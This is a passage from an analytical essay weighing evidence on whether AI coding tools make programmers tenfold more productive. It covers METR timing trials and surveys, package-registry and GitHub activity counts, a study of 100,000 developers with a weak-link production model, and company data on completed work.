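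The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to about 13-fold, so one of them did gain roughly tenfold on the tasks they gave to Claude Code. That person usually ran more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. METR's trials might have missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once, because they timed tasks one by one.

METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. When it compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, the model's were usually higher. Staff members' own estimates of their time savings were also lower. The method leaves out work done without Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the speed and four hours in meetings has a multiplier of 2.5 for the whole day. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing may also add almost nothing to the recorded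 time, which makes the savings look larger.

Much of the work would not have been done without AI. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half were of this kind, making up 47% of the estimated time without AI. If half of the 13-fold figure came from extras with no value, the multiplier would drop to 6.5.

### Time saved and value gained

In May 2026, METR (2026) explained why such extras matter so much. One can measure how much AI speeds up the tasks a person did before AI, or the tasks they do now. The first measure usually understates the gain in value, because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The second usually overstates it, because it includes work that nobody would have done if it still took as long as it did before AI. The true gain lies between the two, provided that people divide their time sensibly.

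In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a multiplier of 1.33. If the engineer keeps the same hours and writes eight pull requests, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a multiplier of 1.5. If value depends equally on documents and pull requests, in the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa also uses, then value rises by a factor of 1.41.

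The three answers differ much more as the gain grows. Suppose an engineer says, truthfully, that today's work would have taken ten times as long without AI. If half the day still goes to documents, the engineer must now finish pull requests 19 times as fast. Value has then risen 4.4-fold, and a day's work from before AI would go only 1.9 times as fast. An engineer can therefore truthfully report a tenfold gain while doing much less than ten times as much useful work.

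METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about this distinction between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents put this figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The 1.3 is close to the speedup that participants in METR's first trial believed they had around that time, when METR measured a slowdown. It may well contain the same error. METR's staff, who knew about that error, gave lower answers than any other group.

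Only seven of the 349 respondents (2%) claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. In Qodo's survey, 17% chose "10x improvement". Some of the gap is probably because METR asked about value and let people name a number, but the samples also differ, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

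### The newest result

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, returned to experiments on individuals, whereas its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with the pace of research at a whole company. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a multiplier of 1.8.

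With a fixed task, participants can't hold back the work that suits AI best, and they don't have to give up AI to take part. But the pilot compares two AI models and has no group working without AI. It also covers only one task, with a clear numerical goal that agents can pursue by trial and error. Fable 5 would make people ten times as fast on this task as they would be without AI only if Opus 4.6 made them about five and a half times as fast, and the pilot didn't test whether it does.

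## New code and packages in public repositories

METR timed a few dozen developers, whereas public repositories cover everyone who publishes code and have records from well before AI tools arrived. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), of the AI research lab Answer.AI, searched the Python registry PyPI for the additional software that a productivity boom should have produced. They found no general surge, but the number of new packages jumped in March 2026, the month they published.

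### Two ways of counting Python packages

The simpler of the two measures is the number of new packages each month. In the years before the study, it mostly fluctuated between 5,000 and 15,000, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made no visible difference. The few spikes came from large amounts of spam and malware.

Anyone can upload a trivial package, so Gallagher and Dimmendaal also looked at packages that people use. They took the 15,000 with the most downloads in December 2025, grouped them by the year they first appeared, and calculated the median number of releases, excluding test versions, in each year of a package's existence.

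The typical package created in 2014 had 6 releases in its first year, compared with 10 for packages created in 2019 and 13 for those created after ChatGPT launched. Most of this rise came too early for AI to explain, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that it happened because programmers were adopting tools that automate testing and publishing. Packages get fewer updates as they age, as they did before ChatGPT.

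The number of releases increased greatly only among popular packages about AI, such as tools for building on AI models. After ChatGPT came out, these packages had a median of 21 to 26 releases per year, while popular packages about other things stayed at around 10. Less popular AI packages had a smaller increase.

This is good evidence against a tenfold gain for the typical maintainer, but the median would barely move if 14% of packages suddenly had ten times as many releases. Gallagher and Dimmendaal downloaded their list in January 2026, when only packages created by January 2025 had completed a first year. Their first-year figures therefore mostly describe work done with autocomplete and chatbots, before coding agents. Comparing packages by year of creation is also a little unfair, because a 2014 package had to stay popular for over a decade to make the list, while a 2024 package only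 had to catch on quickly.

### Skill or money

One possible explanation for why AI packages are the exception is that people who build AI tools are the best at using them. Gallagher and Dimmendaal object that skill alone should have raised the release rate of all AI packages, not mainly the popular ones. This objection isn't decisive, because the most skilled developers may also write the most popular packages.

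The other possibility is that, because investors have put a lot of money into AI, more people are working longer hours on these packages without any of those people being more productive. Packages about AI made up 13% of those on the list created in 2021 and 37% of those created in 2024. This shows that interest moved towards AI, but not that each package had more people working on it.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal say they can't tell from their data whether skill or money has the larger effect. Money seems more likely, because AI packages created in 2023 already had a median of 20 releases in their first year, almost twice as many as other packages of the same age, when AI tools were much weaker than today's. A package that connects to AI models may also need an update whenever one of those models changes, which would raise its release rate regardless of skill or money. Counting releases per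 contributor would be a better test, because extra funding should add contributors, while extra skill should make each contributor produce more.

### The growth of registries after coding agents

In April 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note to their study reporting that PyPI had gained over 25,000 new packages in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025. They wondered whether people would maintain the new packages. Given PyPI's history of spam, one month's count would be weak evidence by itself, but later data from several registries also show an increase.

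Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compared the growth of new packages in three periods. They date the arrival of coding agents to February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. The table gives average yearly growth for PyPI and for crates.io, the registry for the Rust language:

| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
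| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io | 39% | 19% | 123% |

So PyPI only returned to roughly its old growth rate, while crates.io grew faster than in any of the earlier periods. PyPI's 23% growth is also far below the near-doubling in March 2026, so either March was unusual or most of the growth came late in the period.

Malo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the monthly counts that allows the number of new packages to jump, and its growth rate to change, once after ChatGPT and again after coding agents. After February 2025, the annual growth factor on PyPI rose to about 1.2 times its previous value (the trend steepened by 17.9 log points a year). On crates.io it rose to 3.3 times its previous value (119.6 log points). The increases for the Ruby and PHP registries were between these two.

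These estimates filter out spam differently for each registry. A PyPI project counts only if a second release follows within 90 days. A Rust package needs more than one version, and a Ruby package must still be in the registry when the researchers collect their data. For PHP, the researchers had only net additions. The filters exclude some legitimate packages that needed only one release, and they miss spam packages whose makers update them.

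The filters barely change the results for PyPI and crates.io, where the trends steepen by 19.5 and 121.6 log points, respectively, without them. For Ruby, the trend steepens by 118.2 log points without the filter and 84.9 with it, so packages that later disappeared probably made up a good part of the apparent rise. One-off spam can't explain the growth on PyPI and crates.io, but low-effort packages with a second version might.

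### Why the timing can't prove the cause

To see how much their result depended on the date of the second break, Malo and colleagues moved it to each month from August 2024 to August 2025. Growth sped up whichever month they chose. But the best-fitting date was August 2024 for PyPI, half a year before coding agents arrived, and August 2025 for crates.io. These were the first and last months they tried, so a date outside that range might fit better still.

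Other things changed in the same years, including interest rates, hiring and the US tax treatment of software development. Registries can also change their policies. There is no comparison group, since programmers in every language could use AI. The gap between PyPI and crates.io is a reason for caution, because Python and Rust programmers had access to the same tools. Agents may help more with Rust, or Rust may have been gaining users anyway.

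I would still guess that agents caused a good part of the acceleration, because similar changes show up on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code.

### Activity on GitHub

Developers upload their commits to GitHub in batches called pushes. Malo and colleagues report that pushes to public repositories were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Before that, yearly growth had averaged 15%. Pushes rose in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. New public repositories were up 67% over the preceding twelve months.

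Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at merged pull requests in public repositories and the number of new public repositories. Both grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. Merged pull requests accelerated more than new repositories, as one would expect if AI helps more with changing code than with completing projects.

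Some of this growth comes from new users. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* credits AI with making it easier for newcomers to start, but their projects aren't evidence that existing programmers have become faster. Some growth is unrelated to AI. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* describes a surge in Syria that began when the company widened access there after sanctions eased.

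Another problem is that the counts of new repositories come from GitHub's search, which leaves out repositories that their owners have since deleted. Owners have had four years to delete a repository from 2022 but only a few months to delete one from 2026, so the counts exaggerate growth.

Counting only merged pull requests excludes the low-quality AI contributions that GitHub says are wearing out project maintainers. But the owner of a personal project can merge an agent's work without anyone else looking at it.

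### The fourteenfold claim

The most dramatic figures are for commits, but they are also the least reliable. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that the site had received 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. Willison (2026) reproduced the statement, and Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) used it as a measure of how much more code the world was producing.

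The 1 billion figure is almost certainly a different kind of count. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses the same number for pushes and for commits, although one push can contain many commits. GitHub's later figures also imply more than a billion commits in September 2025 alone. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) offers a better comparison because it counts public commits in both periods. They rose from 27.7 million in the last week of September 2025 to 57.8 million in a week of March 2026. That is a large increase for under six months, but it is a factor of 2.1, far below 14.

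GitHub's other totals for that spring also suggest a doubling. *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, by basilsworkshop, quotes the company's chief technology officer as reporting 90 million merged pull requests and 20 million new repositories a month. The monthly averages for 2025 were 43.2 million merged pull requests and about 10 million new repositories, based on totals in It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Unlike the academic studies, GitHub generally counts private repositories, so its totals also cover much of the internal software that is never listed in a public catalogue.

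### The surge of autumn 2026

Activity then rose much further. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) lists 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the year to September 30. GitHub recalculated its older push counts to make them comparable, and the new push total exceeded the 2024 and 2025 totals combined.

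In September 2026, GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts the increase in commits at sixfold and the increase in merged pull requests at fourfold.

The monthly commit figures don't fit the yearly total, however. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026) lists 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. Subtracting September from the yearly total leaves 26.9 billion for the other eleven months. But even if every month from October to April had matched April, and every month from May to August had matched August, those months would add up to only 21.4 billion. Unless some earlier month was unusually busy, GitHub must have counted more kinds of commits in the later figures, and part of the jump between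 August and September probably comes from a change of definition.

GitHub also reported that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. The number of these pull requests rose about sixfold, to 110 million. These figures imply that the number of other pull requests rose from about 90 million to at most 165 million. Agents therefore account for at least half of the total increase, but people also opened more pull requests of their own, perhaps with AI that GitHub didn't detect.

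None of this measures finished software. Malo and colleagues describe an extreme case, an open-source project called the Craft suite that attempts to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs. It accumulated 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code in its first 12 days in public, but by the ratings in its own roadmaps, the typical program is about half ready for real work.

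### Commits that credit an AI tool

Some AI tools sign the commits they help make, so researchers can count AI's contribution more directly. Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, and 87% of these credited Claude Code. Their search can count a commit twice if it has two signatures or if someone has copied the repository, but it misses all the AI work that people commit under their own names. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code had signed over 5% of public commits by early 2026, and they also consider their figure an undercount.

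According to Conffab's figures, weekly public commits rose by 30.1 million between September 2025 and March 2026, and commits signed by Claude Code accounted for 2.4 million, or 8%, of that increase. Either most AI work is unsigned, or something other than AI was adding a lot of commits.

The result also depends on which repositories a study examines. Nesbitt (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software relies on most. The share of commits with an AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but more than half of the active repositories had no marked commits all year, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of them. An earlier analysis of 15 large projects had found markers in less than 1% of commits. When Nesbitt applied that analysis's narrower definition of a marker to both samples, the share was 0.54% in the 15 projects and 3.57% in the larger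 set. Established projects may be slower to adopt AI, or their developers may be less willing to disclose that they use it.

Malo and colleagues counted Show HN posts, the announcements of new projects on Hacker News that had shifted Santo's view. They found an average of 3,846 a month over the last year, up from 823 a month in early 2022. That is a 4.7-fold increase, but it took more than four years. The total number of stories on the forum grew much less, so the share that were Show HN posts rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. People can post the same project more than once, and a post doesn't show that the project works or that anyone used it.

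### How far this is from tenfold

Comparing these rises with the tenfold claim requires a guess at what would have happened without the new tools. If new packages on crates.io had kept growing at 19% a year over the 20 months from February 2025 to September 2026, they would have reached 1.34 times their starting level. They grew at 123% a year instead and reached 3.8 times that level, which is about 2.8 times what the earlier growth rate would have produced.

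By the earlier formula, 1 + 9*a*, a total 2.8 times as high as expected would require a tenfold gain for about 20% of developers. The same calculation for the other counts gives:

| Count | Total relative to earlier trend | Share of developers with a tenfold gain that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New PyPI packages, September 2026 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Public pushes, early 2026 | 1.6 | 6% |
| New crates.io packages, September 2026 | 2.8 | 20% |
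| Merged pull requests, September 2026 | 3.3 | 25% |
| All commits, September 2026 | 4 to 4.8 | 33% to 42% |

For merged pull requests and commits, I used their 2025 growth, 23% and 25%, as the earlier trend. The commits row is the least trustworthy because the definition appears to have changed. All the shares probably overstate how many developers have gained, because I attributed newcomers' work to existing developers and ignored causes other than AI.

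The results also depend heavily on the choice of trend. If the expected level assumes that new packages kept growing at their pre-ChatGPT rates, PyPI's total in September 2026 is only 0.6 times that level and crates.io's is 1.6 times.

If all developers had become ten times as productive and the figures in the middle column fully reflected their extra output, each would be about 10. All are below 5. The claims that developers made in early 2025 fit the data even less well. Qodo's 17% would have meant about 2.5 times as much output by then, but new packages on PyPI had been growing by only 1% a year.

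By September 2026, a tenfold productivity gain for a minority of programmers had become much harder to rule out. But a threefold increase in total output could equally come from a threefold gain for everyone, or from many beginners using AI agents. Distinguishing between these explanations requires following the same developers before and after they start using the tools.

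## From code to release among 100,000 GitHub developers

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they began using AI tools. Added together, the effects of three kinds of tool amount to 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

### How the comparison worked

The study combines GitHub's public records with confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on who used the Copilot tools and when. The autocomplete users subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. The rest adopted coding agents in 2025. Supervised agents ("sync agents" in the paper) edit and run code while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents ("async agents") work on a task independently, then submit a pull request.

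People often try a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits over 11 weeks and never visibly adopted any of the tools. The partner also had to have opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (for some tools, in the same week). They chose partners from the year before because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately.

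They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption, and subtracted the partner's change from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 25 while the partner goes from 10 to 12, the effect is 150% minus 20%, or 130%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment a lot at first. In the week adopters started using a supervised agent, the effect on commits was 259%, but later settled at 109%.

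| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative multiplier | Claude Code alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 | +981% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 | +288% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 | +199% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 | +146% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 | +49% |
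| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 | +29% |

Lines of code were the only measure that rose more than tenfold. Claude Code users made three times as many commits but only 29% more releases. The estimated effects of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own supervised agent on releases were close to zero.

The cumulative multipliers add separately estimated effects. For commits, the sum is 1 + 0.36 + 1.09 + 0.34, or about 2.8. The autocomplete figure comes from different people than the agent figures, three years earlier, so the total doesn't describe any group that the researchers followed from no AI to all three tools. Multiplying the effects would also be reasonable, because many of the 2025 adopters probably had autocomplete already and the agents' gains would have come on top of it. That would raise the multiplier from 17.3 to 49 for lines and from 2.8 to 3.3 for commits, but leave it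 at 1.3 for releases.

### What counts as a release

The way releases were counted limits how large a gain the release figure can show. For each week, Demirer and colleagues took the projects a developer had worked on in the last 12 weeks and counted those that published at least one release. A project that goes from one release a week to ten still counts once. Before adoption, the median Claude Code user in this part of the data averaged 0.55 such projects a week. If that user had only one project, the average could rise to at most 1, which is 1.8 times as high. A tenfold gain could not have shown up for that user unless they also joined other projects.

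It also leaves out anybody who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, since the researchers can't calculate a percentage change from zero. Only about 12% of the agent adopters remain, and developers who publish their first program after adoption are excluded. On the other hand, the release count can rise just because someone contributes to more projects, including ones that other people release.

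The study's measure "repositories worked on" is the number of repositories a developer commits to in a week, and most of those may be old projects. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the cumulative result as 50% more projects, which is easy to misread as 50% more new projects.

### The average developer and total output

All these figures are averages of individual percentage changes, which give a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time professional. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but the two together have gone from 101 commits to 112, a gain of 11%. (The paper gives 5% for this, which is a slip.)

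With supervised agents, the average rise in commits was 109%, but total commits rose by less because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who were already making about 50 times as many. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives a rise in total commits of about 70%.

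A second method, which gives more weight to the busiest people within each group, produces smaller gains for the most active developers. It divides developers into tenths separately for each kind of output. In the most active tenth for each, commits rose 12%, lines of code fell 3%, and releases fell 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Lines of code rose more than 13,000% in the least active tenth, so the very large average is a poor guide to the change among people who were already writing a lot.

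This is probably the paper's most important result for the tenfold claim. Companies mostly employ people who write code all week, and such developers saw modest gains in 2025. These figures fit METR's first trial, which found experienced developers slightly slower with AI that spring, better than the averages do.

### The rise after Opus 4.5

The tools were also improving during the study. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. These early adopters' gain in commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025. They had been using the tool for about nine months by then, so the sudden rise looks more like the effect of a better model than of gradual learning. The autocomplete users of 2022, whose model barely changed, had no such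 rise.

This is one jump close to the end of the data, and Claude Code itself was changing. The paper cites a 44% increase in messages to agents in the code editor Cursor after the new models of late 2025, but this measures use, not output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It also points out that comparisons between agents usually don't separate the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it. That problem certainly affects the gap between Claude Code, which raised commits by 199%, and GitHub's supervised agent, which raised them by 43%. Claude Code runs from a command line, and its early users may have been more skilled.

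The estimates stop in early February 2026, so they cover the agents of 2025 and miss most of the growth on GitHub that followed.

### Would the developers have sped up anyway?

Developers chose whether and when to adopt AI, and the pairing can't fully correct for that. Before the users adopted Claude Code, the median user changed 1,618 lines a week and the median partner 468, although their commits were similar. The two groups' output followed parallel paths in the weeks before adoption, which is reassuring, but some people may still have set up an agent because they were about to start a big project.

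To see how large this problem might be, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the researchers could identify new users from a configuration file, as with Claude Code. After the initial excitement, commits were up 14% among GitHub Pro subscribers, which could easily be chance, and 23% among Docker users. Even if the whole 23% increase among Docker users came from busy periods, supervised agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

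The check is less reassuring for releases. Docker users published 12% more and users of supervised agents 20% more, a difference within the margin of error. The increase for Claude Code users was 17 points larger than for Docker users, and that difference is probably real. Docker doesn't write code, but its users' lines of code rose by 183%. The increase was 179% for GitHub Pro subscribers, though that estimate is very imprecise, and 228% for autocomplete users, which is not much higher.

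### Longer code, smaller commits and more repairs

The study counts both added and deleted lines, so replacing a line counts twice. This and AI's tendency to write longer code inflate the figure in the top row of the table and make the fall to the next row look steeper. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer code doesn't affect counts of commits, pull requests or releases, where the decline continues.

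Developers with agents might also split the same work into more commits. The researchers found that the number of lines per commit had not fallen, but that test would miss smaller commits if the code had also become more verbose. However, lines rose so much more than commits that AI code would have to be about four times as long as human code to hide the splitting, and Kwa used a ratio of 1.83. Splitting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the average gain in commits. It could explain some of the gain among the busiest developers, whose lines of code didn't increase.

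The study doesn't measure code quality directly, but Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects after it was merged. Developers changed or removed lines written by AI agents about as often as lines written by people, but the rate of corrections was 46% higher for agents' lines. This rate is per line, so if a project also has several times as many new lines, its repair work will grow by much more than 46%. Projects that merged more changes without review tended to have more of this repair work.

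*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found no such penalty. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. Popular projects may review agents' work more carefully, and the data end in November 2025, leaving less time for bugs to surface. Extra repairs probably offset some of the gain in output, but neither study measures how much.

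### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the attenuation with a weak-link model. A weak link is a slow stage that limits total output however fast the other stages become. Here the stages are the six rows of the table, and each one combines what the previous stage delivers with work of its own. A pull request, for example, needs commits and also the effort of putting them together and checking them. If *x* is the input from the previous stage and *e* is the effort at this one, the stage produces

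*y* = [*α* *x*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *e*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The weight *α* sets how much the input matters. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily more input can replace effort. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used. As *σ* approaches zero, input and effort must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra input without extra effort is useless.

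Suppose AI multiplies the input by *g* and leaves the effort unchanged. The stage's output then grows by a factor of

[*θ* *g*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*),

where *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%, for small changes. The researchers assumed that *θ* and *σ* are the same at every stage and looked for the values that best reproduce the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. They got *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25. That makes *ρ* equal to −3, and the growth factor becomes

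(0.75 *g*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete's 228% gain in lines means that *g* is 3.28. Cubing it and taking the reciprocal gives 0.028. Three quarters of that plus 0.25 is 0.271, and 0.271^(−1/3) is 1.54, so the model predicts 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down to releases. The last column repeats the calculation for a tool that writes code infinitely fast:

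| Stage | Measured gain with autocomplete | Model | Model with infinitely fast code writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting value) | unlimited |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, going from 3.28 times as many lines to infinitely many adds less than half a percentage point to the gain in releases. When *g* is very large, *g*^−3 is nearly zero and only the 0.25 remains, so extra code can't raise the number of files by more than 59%. Each later stage shrinks the gain further. The paper's appendix gives the one-stage limit as (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)), which is also a 59% gain with the fitted values. A table there lists 26% for the same *σ* because it assumes that *θ* is 0.5.

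### How far to trust the 9% limit

The fit is decent but unimpressive, because the researchers chose two parameters to match five numbers and the model's estimate for pull requests is still well off. The low value of *σ* also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files, where the data are weakest. GitHub Pro subscribers had a similar drop, from 179% to 26%, with no AI involved.

A Cobb-Douglas model that leaves out lines of code and starts from the measured 51% gain in files fits about as well as the published model. Each stage's growth factor is the previous stage's raised to the power of two thirds, which gives predicted gains of 32%, 20%, 13% and 8% for the remaining stages. This model puts no upper limit on the gain in releases, but multiplying releases by ten would take more than 100,000 times as many files. The published model's exact ceiling of 9% is therefore doubtful, but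 the conclusion that faster code writing alone does little for releases still holds.

The model makes a more serious simplification by keeping effort at the later stages fixed. Someone who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing and preparing releases. If effort doubled at all five later stages, the limit for releases would double, from 1.09 to 2.19 times the old level. For a tenfold gain, those stages would need about nine times as much effective effort, which is far more than a developer can free up by typing less. The extra effort would have to come from more people or from AI.

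### Why agents can exceed the limit

Agents supply some of that effort. A supervised agent edits several files at once and can help describe and check a change, and an autonomous agent puts together the whole pull request. The model predicts that if supervised agents had only sped up writing lines, files would have risen by 58% and releases by 9%. The measured gains were 187% and 20%.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea of where the agents helped. To match the measured results, effort would have to be about 1.8 times as productive at the files stage, 1.5 times at commits and 1.2 times at pull requests. At the last two stages the figures are 0.9 and 1.1, practically no change. This fits the tools of 2025, which rarely took part in choosing projects or publishing releases.

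In the model, if agents supplied unlimited finished pull requests but gave no help after that, releases could rise by at most 32%. If agents also removed every limit on the number of projects, releases could rise by at most 59%. Any further increase would require help with the release stage itself.

Human review is another limit. In the model, an agent's work counts only once a person has reviewed it, so a faster agent doesn't help someone who already has more to review than they can handle. If the agent's work needs half as much checking, the same reviewer can approve twice as much. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people do only because AI isn't good at them yet. Better models could remove those without any change in how a company works. Demirer also recommended smaller teams and moving people to the later stages.

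### Agents in projects that already used AI

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied whole projects rather than individual developers, comparing open-source projects that had started accepting pull requests from AI agents with similar projects that had not. In the 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In the 117 projects with traces of earlier use of AI code editors such as Cursor, commits rose by 3% and added lines fell by 6%.

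The 3% is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be just chance. One explanation is that the projects with earlier AI use had already got most of what AI could offer from the editors. If so, the gains from successive tools overlap, and the cumulative multipliers exaggerate the total by adding them up. But those projects were also busier and much more popular, with a median of 423 stars (users' bookmarks) against 68, so their maintainers may have had more trouble keeping up with what agents submitted.

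Even the 36% is well below what Demirer and colleagues found for individuals. The two findings are compatible because a project's total includes people who don't use agents.

Code quality deteriorated in both groups. Warnings from automated checks rose by 18% to 19%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 35% to 43%. The groups differed somewhat on these measures before agents arrived, so agents may not have caused all of the decline.

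*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, and found that the amount of coding was stable. Testing improved a little, and descriptions of pull requests became 77% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened in repositories without visible agents, so Awan concludes that agents were not the cause. However, developers in those repositories may have been using AI privately, which is why Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from the year before.

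### Inside companies

Most professional programming happens in private repositories, which the data in these studies don't cover. Using internal GitHub data from November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that the public records they used let them identify only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private repositories.

Company data fill some of that gap. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three authors work, from January to April 2026. Engineers who took up Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted all four months. They already had other versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding an agent to existing AI tools. It is close to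 the result in the GitHub study, where supervised agents raised pull requests by 9% to 36% among the three most active tenths of developers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose management had ordered staff to double their output. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.5 times the earlier level as they used it more. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. But developers decided how much to use AI, and the most motivated may have used it most. Reviewers couldn't keep up with the additional code.

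The best evidence on finished work comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They had data on 718 companies from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work, and compared companies that adopted AI at different times. After a company adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of planned tasks and whole features that teams completed rose only slightly. That increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. The tasks hadn't become larger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each should take.

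These are averages for whole companies, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so heavy users may have gained more. But completed tasks, unlike GitHub releases, have no low ceiling that could hide a large gain. On GitHub, most of the gain disappears between lines of code and commits, where hobbyists and verbose code distort the numbers. In these companies, code and pull requests grew at similar rates, and most of the gain disappeared later, between the pull request and the completed task. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

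## New apps and how many people use them

App stores show both how many products reach the public and roughly how many people use them. In the first half of 2026, twice as many new apps came out on Apple's App Store as a year earlier, but total downloads rose by only 2%. Both figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks the app market, reported in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026).

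### A decade of new apps

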